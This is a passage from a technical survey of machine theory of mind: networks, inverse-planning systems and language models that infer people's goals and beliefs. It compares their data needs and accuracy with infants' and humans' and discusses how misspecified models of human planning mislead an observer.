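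### Blind agents and false beliefs

ToMnet failed to learn what the blind agents preferred. These agents earned a reward for reaching one particular object, but they couldn't see where it was and behaved the same way whichever object it was. The network's estimate of their preference therefore stayed at the prior. More observation in these mazes wouldn't have helped, because the preference isn't identifiable from the agents' behaviour. If a blind agent gained sight, its preference would start to affect its behaviour, and an observer who had only seen it blind couldn't predict where it would go.

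The agents with limited sight provided a test for false beliefs. Psychologists usually test children by telling them a story in which a character puts something away and someone else moves it while the character isn't looking, then asking where the character will look for it. In the maze version, an agent passed its preferred object on the way to the star, and when it reached the star, the objects sometimes changed places. The agent went back to the object's old place if the change happened out of its sight, but usually didn't if it saw the change.

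For this test, the researchers trained ToMnet on 40 agents, again with four past episodes of each. ToMnet always received the whole maze, so it had information the agent lacked, but it correctly predicted that a change out of the agent's sight wouldn't affect the agent's next step. However, it was too uncertain about where the agent's view ended, and it predicted that distant changes would have some influence.

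The results were much the same when the training episodes contained no such changes. ToMnet can therefore predict this kind of mistake without having seen agents make it. However, the network may have learned only which parts of a maze influence an agent's next step, which is enough to pass the test without representing what the agent believes.

To get explicit statements about beliefs, the researchers trained the agents to report where they believed each object was, and trained ToMnet on these reports. The researchers doubt this will work outside the laboratory, because it requires a kind of access to other minds which human observers lack.

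### Does it take 32 million examples to match a baby?

Jara-Ettinger writes that the best IRL with neural networks needs 32 million training examples to infer goals as well as a six-month-old baby. A baby who learned the same way would need almost 175,000 labelled episodes a day.

The division is correct, since 32 million episodes over 183 days is 174,863 a day, or about six a second for a baby who is awake for eight hours a day. The 32 million matches the appendix of *Machine Theory of Mind*, according to which ToMnet trained on 2 million batches of 16 examples in every experiment except the one with random agents. That experiment used 40,000 batches, or 640,000 examples.

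The researchers used 32 million examples, but ToMnet may have needed far fewer. They write that they picked "sensible-looking values" for their settings and did not systematically try to improve them. To find out how many examples ToMnet needs, someone would have to train it on smaller and smaller sets until it failed.

The 32 million figure is also the number of times the network received an example, and the examples came from few agents. It works out to about 267,000 examples per agent in the experiment with 120 agents, and 800,000 per agent in the false-belief test, which used 40.

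Most of these examples also did not need a person to label them. ToMnet learned from the agent's next step, the squares it visited and the object it reached, all of which an observer can see by continuing to watch. A baby who watches someone reach for a cup likewise sees how the reach ends. Only the experiment with reported beliefs needed information that was hidden from an ordinary observer.

Most importantly, the 32 million examples are population data. The individual data in the reaching experiments were at most 14 reaches by a stranger. ToMnet needed one past episode or a few single steps from a new agent, so by this measure it did as well as the babies. The 32 million should instead be compared with the number of actions a baby has seen in its whole life. At the rate assumed earlier for a 3-month-old, 240 reaches a day, a 6-month-old would have seen about 44,000. That is still about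 700 times fewer than 32 million, although a baby can make several predictions during a single reach, while each of ToMnet's examples required predictions at only one moment.

Jara-Ettinger's comparison also assumes that ToMnet could do what a six-month-old can, but the DeepMind researchers hadn't given it any of the tests psychologists use with babies.

### The same tests for babies and networks

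Gandhi and colleagues designed the Baby Intuitions Benchmark to make this comparison. They turned well-known infant experiments into short silent films in which simple shapes move around a grid. In each test, a baby or network first watches eight films of an agent behaving consistently, then two more, one with an outcome that fits the agent's apparent goal and one with an outcome that doesn't. Researchers measure a baby's surprise by how long it looks at each outcome and a network's by its largest prediction error during the film.

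The three networks that Gandhi and colleagues tested borrow ToMnet's idea of a character description. Two of them predict the agent's next movement, and the third predicts the next frame of the film. Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues later showed the films to 11-month-olds over video calls (*Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, 2023). Their first experiment tested 26 babies on two of the tasks, and their second tested 58 on all six. The table gives the babies' results from the second experiment. For the networks, it gives the percentage of film pairs in which prediction error was higher for the film meant to be surprising, where chance is 50%.

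| Task | What should be surprising | 11-month-olds | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed | Two objects swap places, and the agent goes to its usual place instead of its usual object | Surprised | 26–48% |
| Multi-agent | The familiar agent abandons its usual object, compared with a new agent choosing that other object | No reliable difference | 48–50% |
| Inaccessible goal | The agent chooses another object although it could reach its usual one | No reliable difference | 72–81% |
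| Efficient agent | An agent that used to take short paths repeats a detour after the obstacle has gone | Surprised | 93–99% |
| Inefficient agent | An agent makes a needless detour, after needless detours before | No reliable difference | 50–73% (on a related test) |
| Instrumental action | The agent fetches a key although nothing blocks its way | No reliable difference | 67–80% |

The babies and the networks differed most clearly in the goal-directed task, a version of Woodward's experiment with the bear and the ball. Babies expected the agent to follow the object. One network predicted that it would return to the same place, and the other two mostly predicted that it would go to whichever object was closer. The babies' result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049), but it appeared in both experiments and agrees with earlier research.

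The networks seem to have done better than the babies at the tasks with the inaccessible goal and the key, but Gandhi, Stojnić and their co-authors attribute this to shortcuts. A network that always predicts that the agent will head straight for an object will get the key test right whenever no barrier is in the way. When a barrier did make the key necessary, the networks scored only 47% to 63%. The babies' failures are also hard to interpret. In the multi-agent task, for example, the new agent appeared in only one of the two films, and the babies may have looked at that film longer because the agent was new.

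Stojnić and colleagues conclude that babies expect an agent to act efficiently in a new environment even if it has always made detours before. The evidence for this is thin. The babies showed no reliable surprise in that task alone (p = 0.12), and the researchers rely partly on finding no significant difference from the efficient-agent task. With so few babies, the study could have missed a real difference.

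The researchers also measured the mismatch between each network's surprise and the babies' surprise across all six tasks. The networks scored between 0.30 and 0.49, worse than the 0.14 scored by a hypothetical observer that is never surprised. That 0.14 is the average size of the babies' own reactions, in standard deviations. Because these reactions were weak, any observer with strong expectations would match them badly, even if its expectations were correct.

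### What the networks had practised

The networks' failure in the goal-directed task wasn't due to a lack of examples. The benchmark provides 28,000 training episodes of nine films each, or 252,000 films, and the networks trained on 80% of them. In 10,000 episodes, an agent moves to one object in different places and around obstacles. In another 10,000, two objects appear in varying positions right beside the agent, which always chooses the same one. Another 4,000 show one agent replacing another, and 4,000 show an agent using a key to free itself.

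The networks mastered most of this material but failed to combine it. The goal-directed test required both what they had learned about preferences, from films where both objects were next to the agent, and what they had learned about navigation, from films with only one object. As with Woodward's bear, the eight films before the test fit both a preferred object and a preferred place, so only a prior can favour one over the other. The training films contained plenty of evidence that agents prefer particular objects, but the networks didn't apply it when the objects were further away.

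According to Gandhi and colleagues, babies probably need only eight of these films before the test, while the networks need thousands. This again compares individual data with population data, because the babies had also been watching people for 11 months. If they saw 240 reaches a day, they had seen about 80,000 by then, fewer than the roughly 200,000 films in the networks' training but of the same order of magnitude. The estimate is very rough and leaves out everything babies learn from their own actions. But if it is even approximately right, the number of examples can't explain why the babies did better at this task, so the explanation would have to be the variety of their experience or what they started with.

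More variety in training can make the test easier. Gandhi and colleagues compare their benchmark with AGENT, a similar one from the same year whose training films are more like its test films. A network that copies behaviour does better on AGENT. This could mean that broader training teaches networks more general principles, or only that networks need such principles less when the test is familiar.

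### Fifteen simulated pedestrians

Doering and colleagues used a much smaller training set of 2,040 walks by 15 pedestrians in a simulated town with 24 places to visit. Their network predicts a pedestrian's destination from its estimates of the pedestrian's preferences and beliefs and from the part of the current walk it has received.

The 2,040 training walks aren't directly comparable to ToMnet's 32 million examples. The network went through the walks 300 times, so it received 612,000 examples when counted the same way. It also had less to learn, because all the walks took place in one town, whereas ToMnet had to deal with new mazes. The network's outputs are tied to the town's 24 places, and the researchers note that an open-ended set of places would require a different design.

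The table shows how often three observers named the right destination for the 15 pedestrians from training, on walks the observers had not seen before. Guessing would be right 4% of the time. The planner uses Bayes' rule and a correct account of how pedestrians choose their routes.

| Share of the walk shown | Network with the current walk only | Full network | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 23.5% | 31.7% | 30.2% |
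| 50% | 28.0% | 36.3% | 34.8% |
| 60% | 30.2% | 40.6% | 38.1% |
| 90% | 51.5% | 58.5% | 67.7% |
| 100% | 44.4% | 55.6% | 93.1% |

Halfway through a walk, the network did about as well as the planner. The difference of 1.5 percentage points could easily be due to chance with 480 test walks. At the end of the walk, when the pedestrian is standing at the destination, the planner was far ahead, but this has little to do with the amount of data. The network averages all the steps, so the last one has little weight, and it receives no signal that the walk is over. This is why its accuracy drops between 90% and 100% of the way through the walk. A designer could probably correct much of this without collecting more walks.

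The results for 15 new pedestrians are a better test of what the network had learned about people in general. Halfway through their walks, its accuracy was 36.1%, almost the same as for the pedestrians it was trained on. But the new pedestrians were easier to predict, so the similar accuracy does not show that the network generalised successfully. Predictions based only on counts of where they had gone before were right 15.4% of the time, compared with 12.3% for the others. The planner's accuracy also rose, to 40.4%, but the network did not benefit from the new pedestrians' greater regularity.

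The network also did much worse than the planner early in the walk when the pedestrians were new and had unfamiliar patterns of false beliefs. A quarter of the way through, it was right 17% of the time, compared with 30% for the planner. The route gives little information at this stage, so an observer depends most on what it knows about the person.

### Beliefs are harder to learn than preferences

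The network detected false beliefs poorly, with an F1 score of 0.39 on the test walks, where 1 is perfect. The F1 score is high only if an observer finds most of the places a pedestrian believes are closed and raises few false alarms. In most of the training data, pedestrians wrongly believed that three to five of the 24 places were closed, and in the rest they had no false beliefs. The network scored 0.52 in a second simulation with more false beliefs, and Doering and colleagues conclude that the lower score was largely due to a shortage of examples.

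The additional examples may have helped, but the rise in F1 doesn't show that they did, because F1 rises automatically when positive cases are more common. An observer who claimed that pedestrians believe every place is closed would score 0.24 in the first simulation and 0.46 in the second. The network's lead over this strategy therefore shrank from 0.15 to 0.06.

Removing the part of the network that estimates beliefs also made little difference, changing its accuracy in predicting destinations by less than one percentage point, whereas removing the part that estimates preferences made it much less accurate. Beliefs probably matter little here because a pedestrian rarely has false beliefs about the place they would otherwise have chosen. An observer can therefore predict most walks without knowing what the walker believes, so training a network to predict walks does little to make it learn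 about beliefs.

An explicit estimate lets researchers ask what would happen if a belief or preference were different. To test this, they changed the network's estimate halfway through the walk and kept everything else the same. Replacing a pedestrian's preferences with an artificial preference for one category raised the predicted probability of choosing that category by about 34 percentage points. Changing the estimate so that the pedestrian believed their destination was closed lowered the predicted probability of going there by only 1.5 points, or 2.4 for new pedestrians. Someone who believes a shop is closed would almost never go there, so the network had captured only a small part of the effect.

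The network needs true preferences and beliefs in training, which only a simulator can provide. For real people, Doering and colleagues suggest substitutes for this data, such as the places someone visits as evidence of their preferences. For beliefs, they suggest looking for people who change their route only after a public announcement of a disruption. Such evidence is noisy for any one person but might be usable across many people.

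It's also unclear how much the explicit estimates help with prediction. In the main experiment, the network that had to base its predictions on the estimated beliefs and preferences did better than one that had the same labels but not that requirement. In a separate comparison with five random starting points, the network without the requirement did better, predicting 25% of destinations correctly compared with 20%.

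### Attempts to use fewer examples

Meta-learned IRL applies the idea behind ToMnet to reward functions. The observer trains on many related tasks and uses what they have in common to infer a new agent's reward from a few recordings. Gandhi and colleagues cite two versions from 2019, by Xu and colleagues and by Yu and colleagues, as promising. The observer can also use the recovered reward function to plan in a new environment, which it can't do with ToMnet's list of numbers.

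The method needs less data about each individual but a lot of access to the environment, because the observer has to try out policies to see whether the rewards it has inferred would lead to the recorded behaviour. Gandhi and colleagues therefore couldn't test it on their benchmark, which provides only videos. Two years later, Stojnić and colleagues gave the same reason for leaving out recent IRL methods. Babies also watch many actions that they can't try out themselves.

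Meta-learning also needs enough different agents, which a count of training examples doesn't show. More episodes of the same agents are no substitute. Suppose one agent in five avoids effort, as in ToMnet's mazes, and an observer wants to estimate this proportion. The estimate will typically be off by 1.3 percentage points with 1,000 agents, but by 10 points with 15 agents, as in the simulated town, even if the observer has watched each of the 15 a million times.

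Instance-based models avoid most of the training. They store an agent's past actions and use the most similar cases to predict what it will do next. Doering and colleagues' baseline, which ranks places by how often a pedestrian chose them on ten past walks, is about the simplest predictor of this kind. It needs no population data, but it ignores the current walk and was right only 12% to 15% of the time. Their planner starts from the same ten walks and, when also given half of the current walk, was right 35% to 40% of the time. It could do without thousands of training walks only because the researchers already knew how the pedestrians moved and built that knowledge into the planner.

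Jara-Ettinger proposes combining the two approaches. A trained network would quickly generate a few mental states that might explain an action, and a planner would then check them by computing what an agent in each state would do. The network would no longer have to be right every time, so it might need less training. The planner would not have to search every possible combination of beliefs and desires, but someone would still have to specify how people turn beliefs and desires into actions.

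## Systems that start with knowledge of people

For tasks harder than Doering and colleagues' pedestrian walks, researchers have given observers knowledge of how people act. They have built it in by hand or taken it from language models, which are neural networks trained to predict the next word in very large collections of text. These observers can often infer a goal from part of a single plan.

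### Following a plan as it unfolds

An observer that assumes Boltzmann rationality has to work out how good every action is for every goal the agent might have. In a large environment, this can take hours of computing. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), a program that avoids most of this work by assuming that the agent looks only a limited distance ahead, carries out the partial plan it has found and then plans again. With the settings in the main experiments, the assumed agent examines an average of about 38 possible situations before it acts.

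One of their tasks is a maze with three gems, some of them behind locked doors. Each key opens one door and is then used up. The observer knows the maze and has to infer which gem the agent wants:

1. SIPS starts with ten hypotheses for each gem, all with the same weight. A hypothesis consists of a goal and a plan for reaching it.
2. When the agent moves, SIPS simulates the next step under every hypothesis. It searches for a further piece of plan only if a hypothesis has run out of planned steps or didn't foresee the present situation.
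3. SIPS compares each prediction with what the agent did and reduces the weight of the hypotheses that predicted something else. The total weight for a gem is the probability that the agent wants it.
4. If a few hypotheses hold most of the weight, SIPS drops the light ones and copies the heavy ones. It can also bring back a discarded goal when the agent gets close to it, although it did well in the accuracy tests without this.

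SIPS can recognise the goal behind a failed plan because it assumes limited planning. In one maze, an agent that wants the blue gem should first collect two keys at the bottom. Instead it uses its only key on a door that brings it closer to the gem, and can then no longer reach the gem. When the agent opened the door, SIPS inferred that it wanted the blue gem. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that an agent with limited foresight opens this door 40% of the time if it wants the blue gem and 2% of the time if it wants either of the others. Starting from equal odds, the probability of blue rises to 91% when the door opens. An observer that expected perfect planning with occasional slips might use 0.1% instead of 40%, since opening the door ruins the agent's chances of getting the blue gem. It would then conclude that the agent almost certainly doesn't want that gem.

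The table shows how often SIPS ranked the true goal first, with the average probability it gave that goal in brackets. The last column is for a Boltzmann observer.

| Task | Possible goals | After a quarter of the plan | After half | After three quarters | Boltzmann observer after three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a taxi passenger to a destination | 3 | 53% (44%) | 56% (50%) | 67% (62%) | 86% (81%) |
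| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 74% (37%) | 74% (51%) | 74% (61%) | 80% (42%) |
| Stacking lettered blocks into a word | 5 | 78% (47%) | 84% (83%) | 91% (90%) | 96% (45%) |
| Attacking computer servers | 20 | 65% (56%) | 87% (87%) | 87% (87%) | 100% (53%) |

Given the first quarter of the path to a gem, SIPS usually ranked the right gem first, but gave it a probability of only 37%, hardly more than the 33% for a guess. It needed more of the path to assign the right gem a high probability.

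By three quarters of the way through a trajectory, the Boltzmann observer ranked the true goal first more often than SIPS did. But the researchers had given it an unfair advantage by choosing which states to compute from the complete trajectories, including steps still to come. Without this help, it did no better than guessing in the maze and the server task. It reached 92% without help in the taxi task, where the environment was small enough to compute in full. The main advantage of SIPS therefore seems to be that it needs less computing, and a Boltzmann observer with enough computing power might not need to see more of the plan than SIPS does.

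SIPS also matched human judgments more closely than the Boltzmann observer did. Eight people watched ten trajectories in the maze, six of which were inefficient or failed, and judged the agent's goal every six steps. Their average judgments correlated at 0.89 with those of SIPS and at 0.51 with those of the Boltzmann observer. When an agent turned back to fetch another key, the Boltzmann observer kept favouring the wrong gem, because it treated turning back as a likely slip. The researchers also recorded 30 trajectories from each of five people. After three quarters of a trajectory, SIPS ranked the person's goal first 79% of the time in the maze and 73% of the time with the blocks.

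SIPS used no population data in these tests. It gave every goal the same prior probability, and the researchers set the agent's foresight by hand. They also supplied the environment's complete rules and a list of all possible goals. Nobody has either of these for a person in everyday life.

Later work included many more possible goals. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) had people guess which of hundreds of possible words someone was building out of lettered blocks. Their model first proposes words that fit the letter combinations so far, then uses inverse planning to check whether someone building each word would have moved the blocks this way. It was about as accurate as a model that considers every word, with far less computing. Like people, it could be misled by early letter combinations.

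### When the agent also speaks

People often say what they want, but seldom completely. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem in a maze with four gems, where a robot assists a player. The player makes some moves and then gives one instruction, such as asking for a red key when there are three. The robot has to infer which gem the player wants and how to help.

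The assistant's program, CLIPS, works out for each gem what the player and the robot should do together. A language model then estimates how likely a player with that plan would be to give this instruction, and Bayes' rule combines this with the likelihood of the player's moves. Over 30 problems, CLIPS gave the true gem an average probability of 74%. It gave 55% using only the instruction and 31% using only the moves, little more than the 25% expected from guessing. The average for 100 human participants was 67%. GPT-4V, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepts images, gave 29%, although it received only the final picture of each scene.

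A single sentence can therefore make up for a lot of missing behaviour. The gain from 31% to 74% is probably larger than usual, because the researchers designed many of the problems so that the moves or the words alone would be ambiguous. The method also assumes that the player speaks to get help with a shared plan. Armstrong and Mindermann pointed out that without such an assumption, an instruction would be as open to interpretation as any other action.

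An observer that takes part in the events must also avoid treating its own behaviour as evidence. Otherwise, a robot that hasn't moved yet would conclude from its own inaction that the player must want a gem they can get without help. CLIPS prevents this by updating its probabilities only on what the player does and says.

In a simulated household with 6 to 12 possible tasks, one player might put three plates on a table and ask for "the forks and knives", and the assistant has to infer that three of each are needed. CLIPS gave the true task a probability of 63%, compared with 25% from actions alone. It checks every possible goal, and its designers expect this to fail when there are too many.

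### What language models infer unaided

Language models were already answering questions about other people's beliefs before anyone combined them with planners. Much of the early debate was about false-belief stories like those that psychologists tell children. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), Michal Kosinski had an assistant write forty new stories, so that the models couldn't have memorised them, and found that GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do. Tomer Ullman showed in 2023 that small changes to a story could undo such success. In one classic story, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and wrongly believes that it holds chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the character could see the popcorn. After such changes, the older model GPT-3.5, which had passed many of the original stories, often answered as if the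 character still held the false belief.

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) list scores for BigToM, a collection of short stories in which something changes and the character either notices or doesn't. When the story stated whether the character had seen the change, GPT-4 answered both versions of a story correctly 97% of the time. When it had to infer the belief from what the character did next, it got both right only 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. These results are now mainly of historical interest, but the distinction between reading about a belief and inferring it from behaviour is still useful.

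Zhu and colleagues also found that a language model can contain information it doesn't use. A simple classifier applied to the activity inside Mistral-7B, a much smaller model, identified what the character believed with more than 80% accuracy. Yet Mistral-7B itself answered only 33% of false-belief questions correctly when the story stated what the character had seen. Shifting the relevant activity raised this to 66%, but lowered its accuracy on true-belief questions from 95% to 85%. A lack of training data therefore doesn't fully explain the model's errors.

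Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models*, removed faulty BigToM stories and found that GPT-4o answered 98% of the remaining questions correctly. They also tested reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. On another set of stories, about objects that are moved, o1-preview got every false-belief question right but only 36% of the questions about characters who knew where the object was. It often answered as if the character had missed the move, possibly because characters in published stories of this type usually miss it.

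Models did much worse at inferring goals from behaviour. MMToM-QA (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests this with videos of a simulated person searching a home for an object. The 134 videos average 36 actions each and come with written descriptions of the home and the actions. In one example, Emily walks past a wine glass without picking it up, then opens and closes a kitchen cabinet. The observer must say whether she is more likely to want a wine glass or a cupcake. The cupcake is the better answer because she has already passed up a glass.

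The test has 600 questions, half about goals and half about beliefs, each with two possible answers. Belief questions usually state the person's goal, for example by asking what Elizabeth thinks is in the fridge if she has been looking for wine. People answered 93% of the questions correctly and GPT-4V 44%. When someone opened a container and closed it without taking anything, GPT-4V identified the goal correctly only 4% of the time. Jin and colleagues suspect that it assumed the person wanted something in the container, although taking nothing is evidence that they didn't.

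Kim and colleagues later gave newer models 200 of these questions as text:

| Model | Belief questions | Goal questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74.5% | 39.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 73.5% | 24.5% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 97.1% | 44.9% |
| o1, high effort | 95.1% | 59.2% |

With only about 100 goal questions, even o1's 59% isn't clearly better than tossing a coin. o1 and o3-mini were very good at inferring a person's beliefs when given the person's goal, but no model was good at inferring goals. Reasoning at length didn't reliably help. R1, also a reasoning model, did no better than GPT-4o on beliefs and worse on goals, and Kim and colleagues found no correlation between how much a model reasoned and how well it did. Later models may do better. Newer tests include *Beyond Sally-Anne* (2026) and *Jev-ToM* (2026).

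### Language models inside inverse planning

Inverse planning needs three things that designers used to supply by hand: the possible goals and beliefs, the relevant facts about the situation, and the probability of each action given a goal and a belief. A language model can supply all three, and Bayes' rule then combines the probabilities.

In Jin and colleagues' own method, BIP-ALM, GPT-4 turns the description of the home into simple statements such as "the apple is in the fridge", and another program extracts similar statements from the video. A smaller language model then estimates how likely each action would be under each of the two possible answers. BIP-ALM multiplies these estimates over all the person's actions and picks the answer with the larger product.

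BIP-ALM answered 76.7% of the questions correctly. The fairest comparison is between the same small language model with and without the method. Given only the text, LLaMA 2 was right 50.3% of the time alone, no better than guessing, and 70.5% of the time as part of BIP-ALM. Bayes' rule accounts for only part of this gain, because GPT-4 had prepared the text and the researchers had trained the small model further on 1,000 simulated videos labelled with the person's true goals and beliefs. Even without that training, small models within BIP-ALM did better than GPT-4 alone.

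BIP-ALM depends on a fixed account of the situation. *MuMA-ToM* (2024) tests models with questions about several people interacting, for example by asking each other where something is. BIP-ALM answers only 33.9% of these questions correctly, while LIMP, a method designed for such interactions, answers 76.6%.

*AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) lets the language model choose the account as well. It starts with the latest action and the few mental states that seem necessary to answer the question. The language model proposes possible values for each state and estimates the probabilities that connect them. If the answer is too uncertain, AutoToM adds another mental state or includes one earlier action.

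In one story, a florist called Kavya sees some fresh roses. A monkey then damages them without her knowledge, and she starts arranging a bouquet with them. AutoToM's first model leaves out her action and her goal, and gives a 50% probability that she thinks the roses are fresh. AutoToM then adds both to the model. Suppose the language model estimates that a florist who wants a beautiful bouquet would use these roses 90% of the time if she thought they were fresh and 10% of the time if she knew about the damage. Bayes' rule then raises the probability that Kavya thinks they are fresh to 90%.

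Zhang and colleagues compared AutoToM with GPT-4o, the language model inside it, on five tests:

| Test | What the observer has to infer | GPT-4o alone | AutoToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | Where a character thinks an object is | 77.0% | 88.3% |
| BigToM | What a character in a short story believes or will do | 82.4% | 86.9% |
| Hi-ToM | What characters believe about each other's beliefs | 50.0% | 72.5% |
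| MuMA-ToM | Goals and beliefs of people who interact | 63.6% | 81.4% |
| MMToM-QA | Goals and beliefs of a person searching a home | 44.0% | 75.5% |
| Average | | 63.4% | 80.9% |

The gain is smallest for BigToM's short stories, at 4.5 percentage points, and largest for the person searching a home, at 31.5 points. Bayes' rule seems to help most when the observer must combine evidence from many actions. A version with the relevant mental states specified by hand scored 82.7%, slightly better than AutoToM.

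AutoToM can give a wrong answer with high confidence because it scores each model by how certain the resulting answer is, minus a small penalty for complexity. It stops once the answer is certain enough, even if the language model's estimates are inaccurate. Zhang and colleagues report that these estimates are sometimes poor and that the language model sometimes proposes irrelevant hypotheses.

Thought-tracing, the method by Kim and colleagues, relies even more on the language model. It keeps four guesses about the person's thoughts, written as ordinary sentences. After each action, the language model updates the guesses and rates how likely the action would be under each, on a six-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The method drops weak guesses and copies strong ones, much as SIPS does. At the end, the language model answers the question using the original story and a summary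 of the guesses.

With thought-tracing and an instruction to reason step by step, GPT-4o's score on the 200 questions about people searching a home rose from 56.5% to 69.0%. Nearly all the improvement was on questions about beliefs, where the score rose from 74.5% to 93.1%. On questions about goals, it rose only from 39.8% to 42.9%. AutoToM's larger overall gain may come from using Bayes' rule to compute the final answer, whereas in thought-tracing the language model still chooses it. The two studies used different versions of the test, though, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

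### How far pretraining replaces data

A language model that can be asked about a stranger without any further training seems to solve the data problem. AutoToM does use very little data about the individual. It starts with a single action, and a version that always used every recorded action was less accurate because many of the actions were irrelevant and some were misleading.

But the text used to train language models is population data that somebody else has already collected. It is also unusually informative, because stories, letters and forum posts often describe both what people did and what they wanted and believed. They therefore provide something like the labelled examples that Doering and colleagues could get only from a simulator. They rarely describe every small action, though, such as each cupboard a person opens while looking for a cupcake. This may be one reason why language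 models could answer questions about stories well before they could infer goals from household behaviour, and why BIP-ALM still used 1,000 simulated videos.

Such data help less with unusual people. Suppose that 99 out of 100 people who search a fridge want something to eat, and that the hundredth, Ben, is looking for the remote control he absent-mindedly keeps leaving there. An observer that always guesses food will average 99% across the group but be wrong about Ben every time. ToMnet had a similar weakness with unfamiliar species of agent.

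Methods that ask a language model for a few guesses can miss Ben's goal. If the model picked guesses at random, in proportion to how common each goal is, four guesses would include the remote control only 4% of the time, and it would take 69 guesses for a 50% chance of including it. Language models may do better because they can deliberately list varied possibilities. Reweighting the guesses can't help, however, if the right goal isn't among them. SIPS avoids this problem by giving every goal on its list the same number of hypotheses, however rare the goal is, but it needs that list to start with.

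The experiments above provide only indirect evidence about unusual people. In MMToM-QA, objects such as a remote control can turn up in a fridge. Kim and colleagues considered this contrary to common sense, so they replaced the names of objects and rooms with letters. Their scores therefore measure how well models reason without knowledge of where people usually keep things, not how badly that knowledge would mislead them about an unusual household. Kim and colleagues also cleaned up BigToM by collecting answers from 510 people on 600 stories and keeping only the 249 on which more than 90% agreed. This is a sensible way to remove incoherent stories, but it also removes stories about characters whom people find hard to understand.

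Jin and colleagues tested BIP-ALM on real people's behaviour and report that it generalised to them. Three volunteers each controlled a figure in two apartments that hadn't appeared in training. The researchers assigned the volunteers' goals, so the test shows whether the method can handle how real people search, but shows little about how it handles what they personally want.

People can also be unusual in how they plan. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested SIPS on simulated agents that stacked blocks using a cruder rule of thumb than SIPS assumed. The share of cases in which SIPS ranked the right word first fell from 87% to 43%, although the words were the same.

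Cuzzolin hopes that theory of mind will help machines predict people in rare situations, where there are few or no records. He considers it an open question how this could work if machines must learn theory of mind itself from observation. Inverse planning offers part of an answer, because it assumes that people take sensible steps towards their goals, and this applies to unusual goals too. An observer who has never heard of anyone keeping a remote control in a fridge can still predict what a man will do if he wants to get one from there. The assumption doesn't help the observer guess that he wants it, but a person can easily supply this information. If Ben mentions where he keeps his remote control, that one sentence of individual data may be more useful than a long record of him opening the fridge, provided that he has noticed the habit himself.

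## What happens when the observer's model of people is wrong

An observer that knows all the goals a person might have can still infer the wrong one if it makes a false assumption about how people act on their goals. Researchers call this misspecification. More data helps an observer that is uncertain because it has seen too little. But a false assumption can bias how the observer interprets every observation in the same direction, and then more data only makes it more confident in the wrong goal.

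### A doughnut on the way to the café

Suppose Ben walks from work to a vegetarian café five steps away and passes a doughnut shop after three steps. Eating a doughnut is worth 5 to him at the time, but his regret one step later is worth −4, for a total of 1. Dinner at the café is worth 6.

Ben discounts the future hyperbolically, which here means he divides a reward d steps away by 1 + d. Psychologists use this kind of discounting to explain why people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but take the $100 when day 30 arrives. An agent with a constant discount factor γ never reverses its preference like this as time passes.

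| Where Ben is | Value of a doughnut | Value of the café |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving work | 5/4 − 4/5 = 0.45 | 6/6 = 1 |
| One step before the shop | 5/2 − 4/3 = 1.17 | 6/4 = 1.5 |
| At the shop door | 5 − 4/2 = 3 | 6/3 = 2 |

Ben sets out for the café every evening, but at the door he values the doughnut 1 unit more than the café. With β at 1, he chooses the doughnut 73% of the time, or on about 16 evenings out of 22.

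One observer assumes that Ben plans consistently and considers two explanations: he values doughnuts more by 1, or he values the café more by 1. Each doughnut multiplies the odds that he prefers doughnuts by 2.7, and each dinner at the café divides them by 2.7. A second observer also considers a third explanation, that Ben prefers the café but gives in at the door, and gives it an initial probability of 10%.

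One evening a longer path to the café opens that avoids the shop, and Ben takes it. Suppose someone avoiding temptation would do this 60% of the time, a consistent café lover 5% and a consistent doughnut lover 2%.

| Evidence so far | First observer: Ben prefers doughnuts | Second observer: Ben prefers doughnuts | Second observer: Ben prefers the café but gives in |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 45% | 10% |
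| 11 evenings, 8 doughnuts | 99.3% | 81.4% | 18.1% |
| 22 evenings, 16 doughnuts | 99.995% | 81.8% | 18.2% |
| The same, and the detour | 99.99% | 13% | 87% |

The first observer is almost certain of the wrong answer and treats the detour as a slip. The second observer can't settle the question by watching Ben at the door either, because a doughnut lover and a tempted café lover buy doughnuts equally often. But its hypotheses include the right explanation, so one detour is enough to change its conclusion.

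### How people explain the same walk

The example simplifies one from *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015). On their map, an agent called Alice heads for a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. If she had wanted doughnuts from the start, she would have gone to a nearer branch of the same shop, which was open. Another agent, Beth, foresees the temptation and takes a longer route. The researchers' program jointly infers an agent's preferences, beliefs, discounting and error rate, and whether the agent foresees its own lapses.

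The researchers compared the program with human judges in three experiments. In one, 120 people had already seen the agent go to the café twice and knew that the agent was well informed. They rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of Alice's walk, and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of Beth's.

In another experiment, 71 judges didn't know the agent's tastes or what it knew, and wrote their own explanations of its walks. Beth, for example, might have been heading to the noodle shop on the map without knowing it was closed. The program's three most likely explanations of each walk matched the judges'. Both ranked false beliefs and ordinary preferences above temptation, because temptation fits the walks only if the agent's preferences lie within a narrow range.

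In the third experiment, 50 people saw an agent choose doughnuts twice and the café once, by Beth's route. The program gave a 59% probability that the agent preferred the café, and 54% of the people said that it did. A program that assumed consistent planning inferred a preference for doughnuts. The human result is weak support because the people split 27 to 23. As with the food trucks, the agent also had no real tastes to check their answers against.

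### Missing information and long plans

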